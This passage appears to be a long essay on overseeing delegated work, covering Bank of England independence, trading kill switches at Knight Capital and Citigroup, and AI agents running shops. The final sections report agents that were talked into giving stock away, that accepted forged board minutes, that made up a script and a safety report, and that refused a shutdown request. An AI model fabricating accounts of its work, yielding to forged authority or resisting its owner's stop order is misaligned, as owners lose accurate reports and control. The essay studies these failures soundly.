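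No government has used this power, and Salib and Ghazaleh report that none used the much broader 1946 power of direction that preceded it. During the debates on the 1998 Act, a Treasury minister thought that even Britain's forced exit from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992 would not have met the test, though a war that disrupted oil supplies might. In 2021 the governor, Andrew Bailey, told a parliamentary committee that using the power during the pandemic would have been "a catastrophic mistake".

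A veto can influence a central bank even if the government never uses it. Debelle and Fischer describe a model by Susanne Lohmann in which a government can overrule its central bank but incurs a penalty for doing so. The government never overrules the bank, because the bank responds to large shocks strongly enough to give it no reason to. But the threat works only if the government can tell when the bank is badly wrong, and most chancellors could not work out the right interest rate for themselves.

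### Why a minister can oversee work he could not do well

Until 1997, chancellors set interest rates with the Bank's advice, and could be tempted to cut them before an election. Since then they have only had to judge the result, and they have more help judging it than the owner of the parcel company would have.

The target is one number, and it is a fairly good proxy for what people mean by stable prices. The ONS can get the number wrong, but others can find out. In a June 2025 letter to the governor, the Chancellor noted that a mistake over vehicle tax had overstated April's inflation by 0.1 points (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2025). The corrected figure, 3.4%, would still have triggered an exchange of letters. In New Zealand, the measure was at first less independent of the central bank. The 1990 agreement, in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices*, had the bank publish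 its own adjusted price index with a different measure of housing costs, but required that reputable outsiders be able to verify the calculation.

The committee's members also disagree in public. There are nine, with one vote each, and according to the Bank of England's summary of the Act, the Chancellor appoints four of them from outside the Bank. A Treasury observer may attend and speak but not vote. The Bank publishes how the members voted, so a chancellor can see at least one alternative that an expert was prepared to defend. The Israeli company boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied hardly ever saw a second option.

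Fixed terms protect the members from dismissal over an unpopular rate rise. The governor serves one eight-year term, and outside members serve three years at a time. Parliament's Treasury Committee questions them in public hearings and can call economists who disagree with them.

### Inflation reaches 11.1%

At the start of 2021, British inflation was below 1%, and the governor was writing letters to explain why it was too low. By August it had passed 3%. It reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the letters continued into 2024. HM Treasury (2024) published an exchange of letters that March, when the latest inflation figure was 3.4%.

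The Bank did not predict most of this. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following April, and the committee voted 7–2 to leave its main interest rate at 0.1%. Between December 2021 and August 2023 it raised the rate 14 times, to 5.25%. The Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review* argues that the Bank seriously underestimated the effect of the energy crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Bank first thought the surge was temporary, probably because it relied too much on the assumption that businesses and households would keep expecting low inflation.

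The governor had to explain himself in the letters, but they gave the chancellor no way to test his explanation. In May 2022 Bailey told the Treasury Committee that 80% of the overshoot came from energy and traded goods, and that the Bank could do little about it. A chancellor could confirm that gas had become expensive, but could not easily check the 80% figure or work out how much an earlier rate rise would have helped with the rest.

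Parliament did somewhat better. In July 2021, when inflation was only about half a percentage point above target, the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee asked the Bank to explain in more detail why it expected higher inflation to be short-lived. The committee had expertise of its own, since one of its members was Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank. Its November 2023 report, *Making an Independent Bank of England Work Better*, concluded that a lack of intellectual diversity had contributed to the forecasting failures and called for Parliament to review the Bank's remit and performance every five years.

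Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, carried out the most detailed inspection. The Bank's own board, the Court, announced his appointment in July 2023, whereas Eisenhower had sent his own scientist to Omaha. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) examined how the Bank made forecasts and used them in its decisions. Some of the Bank's software was out of date, and its main economic model had serious shortcomings. Staff had patched the system so often that they had trouble producing alternatives to the central forecast. These problems would not have shown up in the inflation figures or in a letter from the governor.

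He made 12 recommendations, including more use of scenarios that show how events might differ from the forecast. Clare Lombardelli, a deputy governor, presented the plan for carrying them out in *Managing the present, shaping the future* (2024). Scenarios give outsiders some idea of which assumption has failed. They also make it harder to say that the Bank was wrong, since one of several scenarios will usually be roughly right.

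### Did the experts make a mistake?

Forecasts can be badly wrong even when nobody could have made better ones. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that, despite the large errors of recent years, the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. This partly defends the Bank, but forecasters who rely on similar models can all make the same avoidable mistake. In *A Review of the Bernanke Report on Economic Forecasting*, the economists Hendry and Muellbauer (2024) thought Bernanke had exposed "deep-seated failings", and they identified a few others. A chancellor who asked experts whether the Bank had erred would therefore have received conflicting advice.

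Timing makes the result harder still to judge. Changes in interest rates take about one to two years to have their full effect on prices. To prevent much of the inflation of October 2022, the committee would have had to raise rates around the start of 2021, when the country was in lockdown, inflation was below target and few people wanted a rise. The case for raising rates was stronger in the autumn of 2021, when two committee members voted to do so, but a rise then could have lowered the peak only a little.

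A minister who only counts the letters could not tell a faultless committee from one that always aims half a percentage point above the target. Suppose that unforeseeable events push inflation away from the target each year by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of one point. The faultless committee would miss by more than a point in about 32% of years, and the other committee in about 38%.

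Averaging the misses would work better. After n years the standard error of the average is 1/√n, so the half-point bias would be two standard errors from zero after 16 years. Real shocks last more than a year, so it would take even longer. Britain had at least nine chancellors in the 16 years to 2026.

Inflation was again more than a point above target for much of 2025, but a miss in March 2026 was easier to interpret. In February 2026 the Bank expected inflation to return to about 2% from April. War in the Middle East then restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and inflation reached 3.3% in March. Bailey (2026) wrote to the Chancellor that the projection for the third quarter had risen by 1.4 points since February, mostly because of energy. Anyone could check the price of petrol, and it would be unreasonable to fault the Bank for leaving a war that had not started out of its February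 forecast. But Bailey also wrote that services prices had risen 4.5% in a year, which added materially to the overshoot, and the war explained that part less well.

The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), acknowledged and repeated the Bank's projections, even though the government can get another forecast from the Office for Budget Responsibility, its independent fiscal forecaster.

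By autumn, energy prices had risen further. A new chancellor, John Healey, confirmed the 2% target in October, according to Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026). The committee then voted 8–1 to raise its rate to 4%; the dissenter wanted a larger rise. The committee expected inflation to reach about 5% by mid-2027, according to the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026). Xinhua's *Britain's CPI up 3.6 pct in October on higher transport costs* (2026) reports that inflation was 3.6% in October, up from 3.5% in September.

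Members of Parliament have been examining the framework. The Bank told them that the framework's core principles should stay but that yearly remits and open letters were unusual by international standards (Financial News, *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical*, 2026).

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank, asked when a democracy may hand power to officials whom ministers cannot direct from day to day. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he set out conditions that a legislature should check first:

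- It can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences are fairly stable, and failure would impose a serious social cost.
- Governments have trouble committing themselves to the policy.
- The instruments can be expected to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge their use.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and loses.
- Legislative committees can oversee the agency and judge whether the arrangement is working.
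- Society can give the officials enough esteem that they want to keep their side of the bargain.

Tucker also wanted legislators to decide in advance what happens in an emergency, and he wanted the agency to publish the principles it would follow when using its discretion. He liked Britain's yearly remit because it allows "slow-motion learning".

Monetary policy meets most of these conditions, but critics doubt that it meets the fifth. A rate rise hurts people with mortgages and helps savers. Quantitative easing, in which the Bank creates money to buy bonds, tends to raise the price of shares and houses, which benefits people who already own them. A defender can answer that almost any policy has such side effects, that the Bank does not set policy to produce them, and that ministers can offset them through taxes and benefits.

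That answer is weaker when the Bank has to choose which companies to favor. In 2021 the Treasury added the move to a net zero economy to the remit, and the Bank had to decide what this meant for its purchases of company bonds. Salib and Ghazaleh quote an official's complaint that "'achieve net zero' does not tell our staff which bonds to trade". The Lords committee asked the Treasury to clarify. The Chancellor was entitled to define the goal, but he cited the Bank's independence and left part of that decision to the Bank.

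How fast to bring inflation down is a larger choice, and the remit leaves much of it to the committee. In the early 1980s, by Debelle and Fischer's figures, the United States lost output worth 1.83% of GDP for each percentage point that inflation fell, and West Germany lost 3.56%. The two economies differed in other ways, so central bankers' choices do not explain the whole gap. Still, two countries can reach low inflation after very different amounts of unemployment, and a 2% target does not specify which path to take.

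The governor must disclose this trade-off in the open letter, but someone then has to judge whether it was acceptable. When an MP or peer asked in October 2025 how well the committee was supporting growth and the net zero transition, a Treasury minister replied that the government "does not comment on the conduct or effectiveness of monetary policy" (Parallel Parliament, *Economic Growth*, 2025). Ministers have good reason not to comment, because public criticism could look like pressure to cut rates. But that leaves parliamentary committees, which have far fewer economists than the Bank, to make the judgment.

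### What a company or a ministry would fail

An ordinary company could state its goal as a number, such as profit, but its owner usually wants things that the number doesn't measure. A health ministry has the same problem, because no single number covers waiting times, deaths, cost and fairness between regions. If it made one of these its only target, it would probably meet that target partly by letting the others get worse. Much of its work is also deciding who gets treatment first, so it could hardly meet the condition about gains and losses.

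Having outside experts who can check its decisions may be the hardest condition for an AI-run company to meet. The Bank announces one interest rate at least eight times a year, and outside economists can object the same afternoon using their own models and mostly public data. The parcel company makes thousands of decisions each morning using data that only its own systems hold. Outsiders could judge its delivery times, but not whether it chose good routes or treated its drivers decently.

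The reasons for delegating also differ. Chancellors gave up setting interest rates largely because they did not trust themselves or their successors with the power. Section 19 lets them take it back in an emergency, and the Bank's staff would still be there to carry out the order. The parcel owner delegates because she has nobody left who can plan a route, so if she took the decisions back, she would have nobody to give them to.

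Delegation on these terms might work for a narrower job, such as balancing Britain's electricity grid. The grid has to stay close to a frequency of 50 hertz, which anyone with a suitable meter and a wall socket can measure. AI systems could balance it with a fairly small set of instruments, while engineers elsewhere checked their methods. In a serious shortage, though, someone would have to decide whose power to cut first, and a minister could not delegate that decision on the same terms.

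## Automated trading: limits and stop switches for work no person could do by hand

Share-trading programs can place an order and cancel it within a few thousandths of a second. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to something on a screen, so nobody could approve these orders one by one. Firms rely on such programs anyway. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that professional trading without algorithms is now an exception.

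People at a trading firm choose the strategy, such as selling a large holding gradually at close to the day's average price. They limit how much its trading programs may buy, owe or lose, and they can halt trading. Finance suits this kind of control unusually well because most of what the firm cares about is already a number in a computer.

### A rule that Knight had a year to obey

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). It covers brokers who trade directly on an exchange or give customers direct access to one (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

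The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also catch orders that look mistaken because of their price or size, or because they duplicate another order. Both checks happen before an order reaches the market. The broker must manage the financial controls itself and cannot leave them to the customer whose orders they check. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

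Most of the rule took effect in July 2011. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American-listed shares, was still breaking it on 1 August 2012.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and send them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part.

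The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, which removed Power Peg's only limit. Knight did not test whether Power Peg still worked, and nobody noticed the missing limit because the function was not in use.

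The new code reused a yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time. From 27 July a technician installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers in stages, but missed one. Knight also had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation. The SEC thought a double-check could have prevented what followed.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market did not open until 9:30. Knight could have kept SMARS out of the new programme until somebody had looked into the error, a veto with little downside. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

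When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS did not receive that information. SMARS sent millions of child orders for 212 parent orders, which resulted in about 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second, totaling more than 397 million shares.

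Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but no software stopped orders when the account passed it. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and having sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74. If these positions all built up in that account at an even rate, the account passed the limit within the first second.

Senior staff saw positions building up in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones had come from.

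Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Those servers still had Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag now set it off there as well. The technicians had to understand the fault to repair SMARS, but not to disconnect it, and Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect it. The veto came after about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

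Knight already had a better limit in one of its trading groups, where certain strategies shut down automatically when their losses passed a set amount. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

The firm's reviews had the same weakness. Compliance staff listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Eight senior employees had given him similar assurances. They all believed that Knight was complying and did not know about the gap in SMARS, so they could not tell him about it.

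Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### The European kill function

European law requires trading firms to have a stop switch as well as limits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its untraded orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. That information could have helped Knight's staff that morning.

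ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of one button connected to everything, as long as a single decision can withdraw all the orders at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to be able to cancel a member's orders too, for example if the member cannot do it or the exchange finds mistaken duplicates. ESMA's 2026 briefing adds that a firm using someone else's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. An owner who rents the AI systems that run her company would need the same right.

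Cancelling orders does not undo trades, and it would have helped Knight little, because SMARS kept sending new orders until somebody intervened. The regulation therefore also requires limits on price, order size and the number of messages a firm sends. The system must switch off automatically after a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

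Alerts are a slower form of protection. The regulation requires the firm's monitoring systems to produce them within five seconds. That is quick for a person, but at Knight's average rate, SMARS would have made about 7,400 more trades in that time.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings on one screen

An order at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022 triggered both machine-enforced limits and warnings that a person could dismiss. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2024) describes the order's progress almost minute by minute.

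A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for quantity instead of value. The order became 58 million units of a share index, each worth more than $7,600. The trader checked a field that should have shown the basket's total value. But a data feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone expecting to sell $58 million of shares.

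In Citigroup's order-entry system, a hard block cancelled an order and the trader could not override it, while a soft block produced a warning that the trader could dismiss. One trader saw both kinds listed together in a pop-up window of 711 lines, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, counts 65 hard blocks among them. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling. A second window then gave the correct total for the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

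| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Left after the trading system refused seven orders | $189 billion |
| Still free to trade after automatic suspensions | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket, while the soft ones stopped none of it. The trader had less reason to read the warnings because the same window mixed serious problems with hundreds of lines about individual shares. The warning about the basket's total size could not show the amount because data was missing. Citigroup could have shown the total on a separate screen and made the trader retype it, which might have worked, but a hurried person can still get past a warning like that.

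The sale did less damage than it might have because the trading program spread it over the day and other automatic controls suspended 242 of the remaining 284 orders. One index of European shares still fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the start of trading.

The desk that normally monitored these orders had handed monitoring to another desk because of staff leave. The second desk received 284 alerts about large orders and did not pass them on. Its staff telephoned other desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

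The trader found the mistake at 9:07 on a different system, which measured the desk's overall risk. It showed a large and growing bet against European shares, when the desk should have stood to gain from rising share prices. Cancelling took several attempts and another three and a half minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it almost £62 million.

### How far limits can replace understanding

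One more machine-enforced limit would have prevented each disaster or kept it small. Knight needed software that stopped SMARS when its positions became too large. Citigroup needed a hard block on a basket's total value, like the one its New York desk had used since 2013. New York's limit was $4 billion, so it would have cancelled the whole London basket. Both limits would work even if nobody knew about the forgotten function or the broken data feed. The owner of an AI-run company could limit some of its work in the same way. For example, her bank could refuse any payment that would take the month's fuel spending above a fixed sum.

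Somebody has to understand the work well enough to decide where the limits go and how tight they should be. Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on what SMARS sent out. It capped the prices of SMARS's orders, but the cap did not cover the 212 orders that caused the trouble, because they had arrived before the market opened. Citigroup's hard block on each company's shares was $2 billion, which the FCA considered too high to be effective.

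Limits also go out of date. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved 5% from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the limit to 15%. That was probably sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the mistaken orders.

People who do not know why a limit exists may also work around it. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a case from May 2018, when Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same moment for a client. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase and did not know it was half of a pair, so they split it into two smaller orders and sent it again. One of these, for 2 million shares, went through without the matching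 sale. That order pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

An AI system trying to finish its task could also learn to split orders. A limit on the daily total would be harder to avoid than a limit on each order, as long as the software counted every account the system could use.

Other harms do not show up in the size of trades or losses. A program that manipulates prices can make steady profits from small trades and never reach a limit. European firms must therefore run separate surveillance for manipulation. They must also employ enough people who understand the algorithms, and give risk and compliance staff the authority to challenge traders. Regulators evidently do not think limits are enough without such people. *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls*, by the law firm Linklaters, reports that the FCA reviewed ten trading firms and found that most understood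 their obligations well but had weaknesses in governance, testing and deployment.

### What it costs to stop

Stopping a trading program usually does little harm. The firm loses some business and still has to deal with whatever it has already bought or sold, but its customers can send their orders to another broker. People can therefore use the veto without knowing what has gone wrong.

If stopping costs C whether or not there is a fault, and continuing costs H if there is one, an overseer who puts the chance of a fault at q does better on average to stop when qH > C, or q > C/H. Ten minutes of trading cost Knight about $100 million on average. If a ten-minute halt would have cost it $1 million, a 1% chance of a serious fault would have been enough to justify one. Staff who could see billions of dollars of unexplained shares had reason to put the chance much higher than 1%.

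If stopping would do half as much harm as the fault, the overseer has to be more than 50% sure there is a fault before she stops the system. To be that sure, she would need to know a good deal about the work, and she might have to learn it in minutes. Her ignorance is therefore less dangerous when stopping does less harm.

Even in finance, stopping can create new risks. A firm that halts halfway through a set of balancing trades may be left with a large bet it never wanted. If many firms withdrew at once, the remaining sellers might find few buyers. European firms must therefore be able to shut down their algorithms without causing disorderly trading, and ESMA suggests doing so gradually. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that Britain's central bank is considering such switches for AI failures. A switch that stopped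 the whole market would require more caution than one for a single broker, because customers would have nowhere else to trade.

Many organizations cannot stop without causing disruption, and the harm they can do is hard to count. A hospital's supply system cannot shut down for an afternoon while engineers look for a fault, just as a Patriot crew could not safely hold its fire against a real missile. If an electricity grid's usual operator stops, somebody or something else must start balancing the grid immediately. An aircraft maker can halt its factory, but the faulty aircraft it has already sold will keep flying unless airlines or regulators ground them.

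A benefits agency has a different problem with limits. If its software wrongly refuses thousands of claims, the agency spends less than it should, so a spending cap would not stop the software. Shutting the software down would also leave people entitled to benefits unable to pay their rent. The agency could instead limit how many claims the software may refuse in a week before a person has to review a sample, but that person would need to know benefits law.

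Some of these organizations could prepare to make stopping less disruptive. A hospital could keep a few weeks' stock of essential medicines and some staff who still know how to order more by telephone. It would have to pay for both every year, even in years when nothing went wrong.

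## Shops run by AI agents: an owner's instructions put to the test

An office vending machine is a low-stakes place to test whether an AI agent will follow its owner's instructions, because people can buy snacks elsewhere if the machine stops working. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI agents by letting them run businesses. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. A version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran it for about a month.

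Anthropic's *Project Vend* reproduces part of the owners' instructions. They gave Claudius one objective, which was to make a profit by stocking the machine with popular products from wholesalers. Claudius would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It was told not to order much more than the shop could hold, which was about 10 of each product per slot and 30 in storage. Andon Labs would restock the machine for an hourly fee. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email wholesalers, though Andon Labs was secretly playing their part.

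Claudius lost money, often by being too agreeable. It sold tungsten cubes, a craze among the staff, at a loss because it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. Customers also talked it into discounts and free items. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up nearly all its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

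The objective was clear and easy to measure, but the owners had set no minimum price, so Claudius could sell below cost until it went bankrupt. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. If so, Claudius was also trying to please whoever was talking to it, an aim its owners had not set.

Andon Labs had similar trouble elsewhere. By August 2025 it had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with total sales of more than $14,000. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One agent held a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck, and let a customer buy $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. A customer had also persuaded it to score people for "trust" and "business" in every message, and it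 seemed to prioritize those scores over profit. Then someone asked whether the sale was financially viable, which took no knowledge of retail but did require noticing that there might be a problem. The agent calculated that it had promised goods costing about $493,345 in return for $40, asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

### An AI chief executive and a checklist

For the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools. It could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay for anything itself, so every purchase went through a person. The companies also gave it a boss, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss.

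Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes what changed after Seymour Cash arrived:

| Concession to customers | Change |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Items given away | Halved |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

A 20% discount on a $10 item gives up $2, while a refund gives up all $10, so one extra refund cancels the saving from avoiding five such discounts. An owner who watched only the first two rows would have missed this and thought the problem nearly solved. Seymour Cash refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents stopped discussing business and exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

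Anthropic considered making Claudius follow procedures one of the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius now had to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic thought the chief executive, by contrast, had not helped much and might even have done harm. By the end of the phase, the business rarely had a week with a negative profit margin.

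The comparison was uncontrolled, since the models, tools and instructions all changed during the phase and Anthropic's staff grew tired of pressing for bargains. Still, the explanation is plausible. An agent with a target for profitable sales still needs to know what a tungsten cube costs, and a rule can require it to look that up. Seymour Cash also ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

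Procedures are harder to write for an owner who cannot do the work, because someone first has to know which step the agent keeps getting wrong. Anthropic's staff could see that Claudius was guessing at prices, but the owner of the parcel company might not be able to spot a similar mistake in a routing decision.

Even a good checklist has gaps. A customer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree. Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law banning such contracts, which nobody had thought to list among the shop's limits. Claudius also tried to hire an employee to watch for shoplifters at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone.

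### The forged board minutes

Anthropic next lent the system to the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried both the earlier version and the one with a chief executive. Joanna Stern, the paper's technology columnist, described the results in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). One reporter, Katherine Long, sent the first version more than 140 messages and convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free.

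The second version was meant to be harder to manipulate, so Long invoked an authority above the chief executive. She produced a document stating that the business was a public-benefit corporation, a kind of company with a social purpose, and that its mission included fun for the Journal's staff. She also forged board minutes that said the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions, along with all for-profit vending. The agents discussed the papers, accepted them and stopped charging.

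The reporters ended up with nearly all the stock. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, lists a PlayStation 5 among the items given away. The business lost hundreds of dollars.

Long's first trick, the Soviet story, made Claudius lose track of its job. Her second, the minutes, left the agents still trying to carry out the board's wishes but gave them false information about what those wishes were. A more obedient agent would have been no safer, because an owner's power to set goals and order a stop protects her only if the agent can tell her orders from everyone else's.

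Other agents made the same sort of mistake. One Andon Labs agent could see only the names of the people writing to it on Slack, so some customers copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and got the agent to agree to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. A person still had to approve the final purchase, so nobody got a laptop. Another Andon Labs agent created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

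Claudius once acted on an instruction that nobody had given. On 31 March 2025 it began to insist that it was human, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was human. The agent gave employees this explanation and went back to normal.

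### How an agent could check who is in charge

The owner can solve part of this problem with ordinary security methods. The software should identify people by something harder to copy than a display name, such as a login. It also needs a list of what each account may request, so that a customer can ask for crisps but cannot change the company's purpose. For the largest changes, the agent could ask for confirmation through a second channel, as a bank does when it checks an unusual transfer by calling the customer on a number it already has.

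These checks work best outside the language model, in ordinary software that the agent cannot override. For example, the software can require a digital signature, which a persuasive letter doesn't make any easier to forge. A model judging whether a document looks real can be right most of the time and still fail, because an attacker can keep trying. If it catches 99% of forgeries and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At every site, Andon Labs usually saw more than one attempt a day to fool its agents.

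But authentication would have stopped only Long's second trick, because her first did not involve an order from anyone in authority. As long as the agent can set prices, customers can try to talk it into low ones, so the owner also needs a minimum price that the checkout enforces whatever the agent decides.

A later agent, Vendo from Andon Labs, did better. It was buying supplies for a conference that Fortune held in June 2026, and about 25 Fortune journalists tried to trick it before the event. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Vendo refused to supply firearms and marijuana. When one editor then sent a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, to make a request look official, Vendo rejected the request. It may have done so because of what was requested, without recognizing the forgery, so this is only weak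 evidence that it could tell who was in charge.

A Fortune staff member also asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. If the staff member had no right to give that order, Vendo was correct, since otherwise any customer could close the shop. If the order had come from the owner, refusing would have defeated her veto. An agent that learns to distrust instructions must still obey its real owner, and she would be wise to keep an off switch that works even if the agent doesn't recognize her.

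### Andon Market

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from refrigerators to a shop on Union Street in San Francisco. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna, which also runs on Claude, $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna was told to open a store and make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and sells books, candles, prints, games and a few snacks.

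Andon Labs had already chosen the premises and the purpose, and it kept some of the most serious responsibilities:

| Matter | Luna's part | Andon Labs' part |
|---|---|---|
| Brand, stock, prices and opening hours | Decided | Supplied the money |
| Builders and decorators | Found and paid them | None reported |
| Staff | Chose them and set their shifts | Employed them, with guaranteed pay and legal protections |
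| Dismissal | Recommended it | Prompted, reviewed and carried it out |

The employment contracts limit Luna better than an instruction to treat workers fairly would. Luna can write a bad rota or forget to praise someone, but workers' wages do not depend on its judgement, because the contracts oblige Andon Labs to pay them.

Accounts differ on how freely Luna runs the rest. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website, Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. That week it had ordered tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on commission and changed staff schedules, all without prior approval. It took broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board", its name for the people at Andon Labs. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the news site SFGATE who concluded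 that people still had to rubber-stamp any decision Luna made.

Luna's own description is poor evidence because similar agents have given false accounts of their work. When an Andon Labs employee asked a vending agent how it placed orders on Amazon, the agent described a script that filled the shopping basket and then waited for a person to click. It gave the script's name and inputs when pressed for details, but the script did not exist. Another agent made up a safety inspection report, with a date, findings and a link, when asked for the latest one. Andon Labs caught both fabrications because its staff knew what the agents could do. An owner without that knowledge might have accepted the inspection report as real.

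A clerk at the shop run by the AI agent Luna told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that had a checklist. He sometimes ignored Luna's requests to look for something in the back because he did not want to leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photographs of the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still thought Luna was a decent manager and liked its flexibility about time off.

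### Seventeen late arrivals

One of Luna's workers was late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed. The staff handbook Luna had written called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and dismissal if the lateness continued, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing a report by The Decoder. But the handbook had dropped out of Luna's working memory, and Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. It had also told staff not to worry too much about being late.

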